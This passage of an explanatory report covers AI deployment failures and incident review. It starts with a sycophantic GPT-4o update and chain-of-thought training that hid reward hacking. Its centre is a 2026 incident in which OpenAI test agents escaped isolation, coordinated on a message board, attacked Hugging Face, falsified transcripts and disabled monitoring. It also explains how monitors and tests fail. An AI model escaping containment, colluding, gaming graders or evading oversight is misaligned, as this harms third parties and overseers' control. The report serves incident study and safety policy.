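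Anthropic's evaluations, the tests it uses to measure answer quality, missed the problems that users described. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Claude also runs on three types of hardware, and each bug produced different symptoms on each type, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. The company rolled back the faulty setting on 2 September, but the routing fix did not reach the last cloud platform until 18 September, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*. That was more than six weeks after the first bug appeared.

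This was a gray failure, visible to users but not to the company's monitoring. Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. An evaluation on a separate test machine can measure the model but will miss a fault in the servers between the model and the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company produced and checked the April update.

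Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as ones for correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

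OpenAI then tested the combined model. It did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and ratings and usage from a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were mainly about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

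OpenAI's measurements of its ChatGPT update were good, but its testers felt a vague unease about it. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then began to praise almost any idea, and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI found that the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

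By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it should have paid more attention to the testers, though this is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable a warning their unease is. The company now treats behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

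### Staged release and identical copies

A small first stage limits the damage from a bad model just as it does from bad code, and the number of requests each stage needs is calculated the same way. But a stage can only stop faults that its measurements record as faults. OpenAI's trial users liked the new GPT-4o, so a larger trial would have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy flattery for a day and find out weeks later that it led to a bad decision.

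Developers can also change a model's behaviour without touching its weights, and they have sometimes released such changes less carefully. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three changes in the software around its models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, to make it faster. Users preferred better answers, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
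- On 26 March, it introduced a feature to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction four days later.

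The bug in the deletion feature had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard for engineers to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Releasing to employees first is useful only if they use the version customers will get, and Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will run the exact public version. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before it spreads further. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare made similar changes after faulty configuration files caused their outages.

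Once a rollout is complete, every user has the same model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, all with the same default personality, when an update made it flatter them. A thousand human advisers would have given some bad advice, but they would not all have started flattering people on the same day. Identical copies are also poor at checking one another because they may share a blind spot.

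However, identical copies make faults easier to study and repair, because engineers can reproduce a failure on any copy and one correction reaches them all. Infrastructure also runs the risk of identical copies failing together, as CrowdStrike's crash on 8.5 million machines showed. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping more than one model in service and using a different model as the reviewer. When Anthropic tested its models on the faulty code from March, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not, though this is a single case and the newer model may simply be better at the task.

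### Rollback and retraining

Rollback carries over to AI models better than any other practice, because a developer can store the old weights and reload them without knowing what went wrong. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o before it had worked out the cause of the problem. The rollback took a day because OpenAI had to move a very large service to another model without causing new problems, whereas Cloudflare reversed its December 2025 change in about a minute. OpenAI also changed the system prompt, which was a faster but partial remedy.

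A rollback can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed, and it is impossible once a developer has published the weights for others to download. It also removes everything in the update, good and bad. Linux developers can usually revert one harmful change and keep the other 15,000 in a release, but retraining adjusts weights throughout a model, so there is no separate piece to take out. If an update combines five changes to the training, they can be included or left out in 32 (2^5) combinations, and testing each one would require its own training run.

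Retraining can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Researchers have found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks could also attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either. A kernel change can have unintended effects too, but developers can read the code to see what the change affects, which they cannot do with a model's weights.

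The best reply is that operators of grown systems can't predict distant effects either. In 2019, Torvalds needed only a user's report to revert the correct kernel change that had exposed an unrelated bug. AI developers can likewise run the same tests before and after each update and reject any update that makes something important worse. They may also learn to predict more of the effects. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a particular trait more common. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, worked on it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The method could help find the cause of an unwanted trait, but researchers first have to decide which traits to measure, and OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy.

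### Behavioural tests and models that recognise them

A behavioural test gives a model a task or question and checks the answer. Like the automated tests for Linux, it can catch a regression without anyone understanding the cause. But it has to be large enough to detect small losses. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of tasks and an update lowers this to 67%. With 500 tasks, chance alone typically changes the difference between two versions by

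√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500)

or about three percentage points, as much as the real loss. With 5,000 tasks the figure is 0.9 points, and the loss stands out.

The choice of test tasks matters as much as their number. Anthropic spent several weeks testing a line in Claude Code's system prompt that told Claude to write at most 25 words between steps, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. The tests found no regression. When users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop that they traced to this line. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt.

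Unlike a grid relay or a web server, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. *Why do models task game* reports experiments on task gaming, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether it could earn points for partial success. Apollo Research has found that models increasingly reason about how someone might be testing or grading them.

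A passed test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in one out of ten tests that it does not recognise. If it recognises none of the tests, about 30 would reveal the fault with 95% probability. If it recognises 90% of them and behaves well in those, about 300 would be needed. If it recognises all of them and behaves well, no number of tests would reveal the fault.

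Developers can respond by making tests more like ordinary use, for example by building them from real tasks, and by comparing the results with a sample of live conversations. They can also vary what a model believes about oversight and see whether its behaviour changes, as the experiments on task gaming did. Apollo points out that reasoning about oversight is not harmful in itself. A failed test is still good evidence of a fault, even if the model recognised the test. Behavioural tests are therefore worth running, but a developer can't be sure that a model hasn't recognised a test, so good results should count for less as models get better at recognising tests.

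### Monitoring without a grid frequency

The usual measurements of errors, delays and spare capacity apply to AI services with little change. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn up with Swedish companies and public agencies, cites a review which found that most monitoring of deployed models covers technical figures such as speed and accuracy. Fairness, privacy and the effects on an organisation's work get much less attention.

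Nobody has found a measure of an AI model's behaviour that is as useful as frequency is on a power grid, where a drop can trigger load shedding automatically. User ratings can rise when a model becomes more flattering. Accuracy on test questions doesn't show whether a model encourages a user's delusions, and a model that rarely refuses requests could be helpful or could be assisting criminals.

Grid operators also need more than one measurement. In Spain in April 2025, the frequency was normal while the voltage was getting out of control. Website operators have always had to combine several measurements, and an AI developer can do the same by setting a limit for each kind of behaviour and stopping the rollout if any limit is crossed. Jönsson and colleagues recommend setting such limits before each stage and treating them as provisional, because the full effects appear only in real use. More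 measurements also produce more false alarms, and people have to judge many of the alarms. An automatic response as fast as load shedding is therefore realistic for crashes and timeouts, but much less so for bad advice.

### How training can spoil a signal

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, often with the help of other models, for signs that a model intends to cheat. Few other signals can reveal why a model did something, but training can make this one less informative.

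Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well as its results. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The following figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related words appeared, fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with such shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

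Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the total then rose by 26%, to 1,260. The number of shortcuts it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number it left out would have grown from 112 to about 459. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

This small training run did not produce a released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the amount of open discussion stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The control room's alarms in Ohio in 2003 stopped because a program had stalled, whereas here the training made the warnings rarer while the problem they should have revealed became more common.

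Anthropic has made a similar mistake in models that it did release. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, to the scoring system in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic had already found and reported a separate, much smaller error.

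The effect is disputed. One commenter argued that the affected episodes involved tasks such as operating a computer, which would be scored only on whether the model completed them, so its reasoning would not have affected the score. Others replied that a scoring model could easily mark down an answer whose reasoning mentioned a plan to cheat. Another commenter noted that a later model, with much less exposure, did not do significantly better or worse on tests of hidden misbehaviour.

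A routine check of 100 random episodes would probably have caught the error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.92^100, or more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, the chance would be below 1%. Developers could find such cases automatically by changing only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the score changes. Neither check requires them to understand the model.

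Developers also have to make sure their monitoring covers everything it should. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

### Waiting periods and early government access

Some proposals from 2026 would give people more time to find faults before a powerful model spreads or helps build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established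 companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the American government could examine the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their public release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's actions amount to one in practice. It points out that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

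A waiting period is useful only if people can find faults during it. OpenAI needed three days of public use to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy, and Anthropic needed weeks and many users' complaints to track down its serving bugs. A few dozen testers with an unreleased model would see far fewer conversations in 30 days than ChatGPT's users produce in an hour. They can partly make up for the smaller number by looking for specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, which ordinary users would seldom reveal. Amodei's proposal is better for finding other faults, because a company could use the new model for other work during the wait and watch how it behaves.

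Early access is also risky because testers may work with versions that have few safeguards. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models. It also asked its testing partners to use more secure test environments, agree on the scope of each test in advance and monitor the models while they run.

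## Reviewing and reporting AI incidents

When an AI model misbehaves because of what it learned, reviewers can often reconstruct its actions in great detail, and can sometimes tell when the tendency appeared during training. Proving which part of the training produced the tendency is much harder. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the independent investigation did not cover that question.

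### The evidence a model leaves

An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task, usually over many steps. Its transcript records each action and its result, often with the reasoning the model wrote. The developer also has the training data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. By contrast, investigators of the Iberian blackout had no recordings from some power stations.

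However, the developer has no list of separate changes to search by bisection, because training blends the effects of huge numbers of examples into the same weights. The written reasoning can also leave things out, as it did in Google's accidental experiment, so reviewers have to compare it with the agent's actions. If an agent writes that it only wants to finish its task but keeps working after finishing it, its explanation is at best incomplete.

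### Tracing behaviour back to training

A developer can find out when a behaviour appeared by giving every checkpoint the same test and recording how often the behaviour occurs. If it appeared suddenly and never went away, bisection would find the first checkpoint that shows it, out of 1,000, in about ten tests. But learned behaviour often grows gradually, and the model may have practised thousands of tasks between checkpoints. The comparison then narrows down the period without identifying a cause.

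OpenAI did something similar after the July incident, using AI monitors to search the reasoning and actions in transcripts of millions of runs from training. It found that agents increasingly explored parts of their computer environment they were not supposed to use during one training run that contributed to the main model involved. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about as common as before, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

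The search also turned up examples of training that had rewarded this behaviour. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI concluded only that such rewards "may have contributed" to what happened later. That caution seems right, because two things can rise together during training without one causing the other. OpenAI had also tuned its monitors to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitors could easily have missed a different cause.

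A developer can test a suspected cause by repeating the training without it. If the behaviour disappears, the removed part probably contributed to it. But two runs on the same data can differ by chance, so the developer may need several runs with the suspected cause and several without, which is very expensive for a large model. Smaller models are cheaper to retrain, but they may not be capable of the behaviour. And if either of two sets of tasks is enough to teach a model to cheat, removing only one changes little, so the developer may wrongly rule out both.

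Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that accompany a concept such as deception, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. This can reveal an influence that the model's written reasoning leaves out, but not which training examples created the pattern. Researchers cannot rule out a hidden motive just because they failed to find one, since they can explain only some of the activity in a large model.

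### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

Agents found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).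 Nearly all the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, but about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

OpenAI investigated the incident with outside advisers, including CrowdStrike. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research separately studied the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the first beginning on 29 July, and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

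On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that used the message board for something else. After METR pointed out the limits of this material, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some of these were already in the first set. METR then significantly revised its report.

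All the transcripts included the agents' full reasoning, and the investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. That precaution was sensible, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model behaved under other conditions. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR stated that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

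### Motive and coordination

Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

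Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag without solving the task. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers.

The agents' actions support this explanation. They continued the attack days after finding correct flags, which would make little sense if the attack were only a way to get the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

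The agents were surprisingly coordinated. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents that were nearly out of time risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. Of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training in which agents could work together through an approved tool.

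Even so, the agents were far from united. Agents disrupted one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

### What the investigation left open

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. METR found false records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

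Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. It overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. Another company's model might have missed different things, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential transcripts with a competitor to use one.

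METR's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. It also covered events only up to 13 July, although agents kept breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. METR gave a fairly detailed account of what happened during the attack and why, but the public has to rely on OpenAI for much of what came before and after.

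### Missed warnings and OpenAI's response

In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another test in which agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand why the message board mattered.

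OpenAI reports that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI as claiming that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The accounts differ on whether OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity late or failed completely.

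OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but it had not applied them to these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, since the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight.

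It also introduced stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and clearer rules about who can stop a test. New training rewards models for reporting that a task is impossible and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. In preliminary experiments, adding the standard instructions and surrounding software from its public products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This comparison changed only the test conditions, so it is better evidence about a contributing factor than the trends from training. In August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

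### What companies have to report

The table shows the main reporting duties and promises as of December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases |
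| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Paris Call | Shared alerts about serious incidents | None |

High-risk systems include AI used in areas such as recruitment, and AI in some regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. The separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. But the Act mainly applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it is unclear how far it covers an unreleased research model like the one in the July attack.

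SB 53 has gaps too. Under its definition, as set out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exception for deception tests may not apply. However, METR found that when agents wrote about altering their transcripts, the purpose was to fool the automatic scoring program, and it saw none that gave deceiving people as a reason. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

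Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary Paris Call on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

### Gaps in incident reporting

Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions, databases and reporting forms that governments and researchers use for AI incidents. Some definitions cover events that could have caused harm, while others, including the EU's, require actual harm. There is no agreed way to decide when an incident begins and ends, or whether the same fault in many copies of a model counts as one incident or many.

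Such differences can change how many incidents a company appears to have had. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have withheld the others or used a narrower definition in public. Without a shared definition, outsiders cannot tell which from the totals alone.

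Companies using the European Commission's form report when an incident ended, which could mean either the date they repaired the system or the date the harm stopped. They need to give relatively little information about causes at first and can leave firm conclusions for a final report. That seems sensible for AI, where the first explanation may well be wrong. A form with detailed categories, like the one proposed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes incidents easier to compare, but it may lead a company to choose a cause too early.

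Companies also need people outside their monitoring teams to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure was about 26% on the Microsoft platform described earlier. Someone harmed by a model's advice may be the only person who knows about the harm, but there has been little work on helping the public report such cases.

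### Openness and liability

Within days of the attack, people in the industry were asking OpenAI to explain it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report, which OpenAI published about a month later.

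In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state's evidence includes OpenAI's own publications. In one, the company disclosed that its internal agents could disable monitoring.

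A company that sees its own findings used against it may publish less. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, argued that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI developer had identified, after OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating the report. Europe's inquiry into the Iberian blackout partly avoided this problem by leaving liability to national authorities.

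California's case for liability is also strong. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in an inadequate environment, and missed earlier warnings. If publishing a report protected a company from legal action, it could take the same risks again and just publish another report. A court can also demand documents that METR never saw.

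The possible penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users misled by the company's statements, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and change its practices.

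It is too early to know whether the lawsuit will reduce disclosure. OpenAI kept publishing unfavourable findings in October and November, after California announced its investigation, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company's lawyers made those publications less frank.

### An independent investigator

METR has proposed that independent researchers investigate serious incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower early reports to give the public basic facts sooner. The July inquiry was closer to one of these early reports. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and agreed on the questions with METR, which depended on the company's cooperation throughout.

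A public investigator with legal powers could choose its own questions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, can demand evidence but cannot punish anyone. American law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, though the parties can use the underlying facts. A similar body for AI would let companies cooperate with less fear that what they disclose will be used against them, while regulators could still gather their own evidence.

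Such a body would need staff who understand how developers train large models, and most of those people work for AI companies. It would also need secure access to transcripts, training data and sometimes the model itself, which would be valuable to competitors and hackers. These are serious obstacles, but METR's six days at OpenAI showed that outsiders can learn a lot without taking the data away.

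### Reporting near misses

The warnings OpenAI missed in May and June were near misses, so a reporting system that only covers incidents causing harm would not have collected them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting AI near misses. They cite a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to require companies to report incidents and near misses of any severity.

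The main objection to mandatory reporting is the number of reports it would produce. A company may run millions of tests, and an agent that tries a forbidden web address and gives up does not need a formal inquiry. A workable rule could depend on what the agent attempted. METR (2026) grades agent incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope and what it did to avoid detection. A regulator could require a report of any incident above a certain level on either scale, even if the agent did no damage. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the agents that took over an internal service in June.

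Companies would also need some protection when they report incidents promptly and honestly, as pilots have under the American aviation system. This could cover the reported event but not excuse a company that recognised the danger and then resumed the same test without fixing it.
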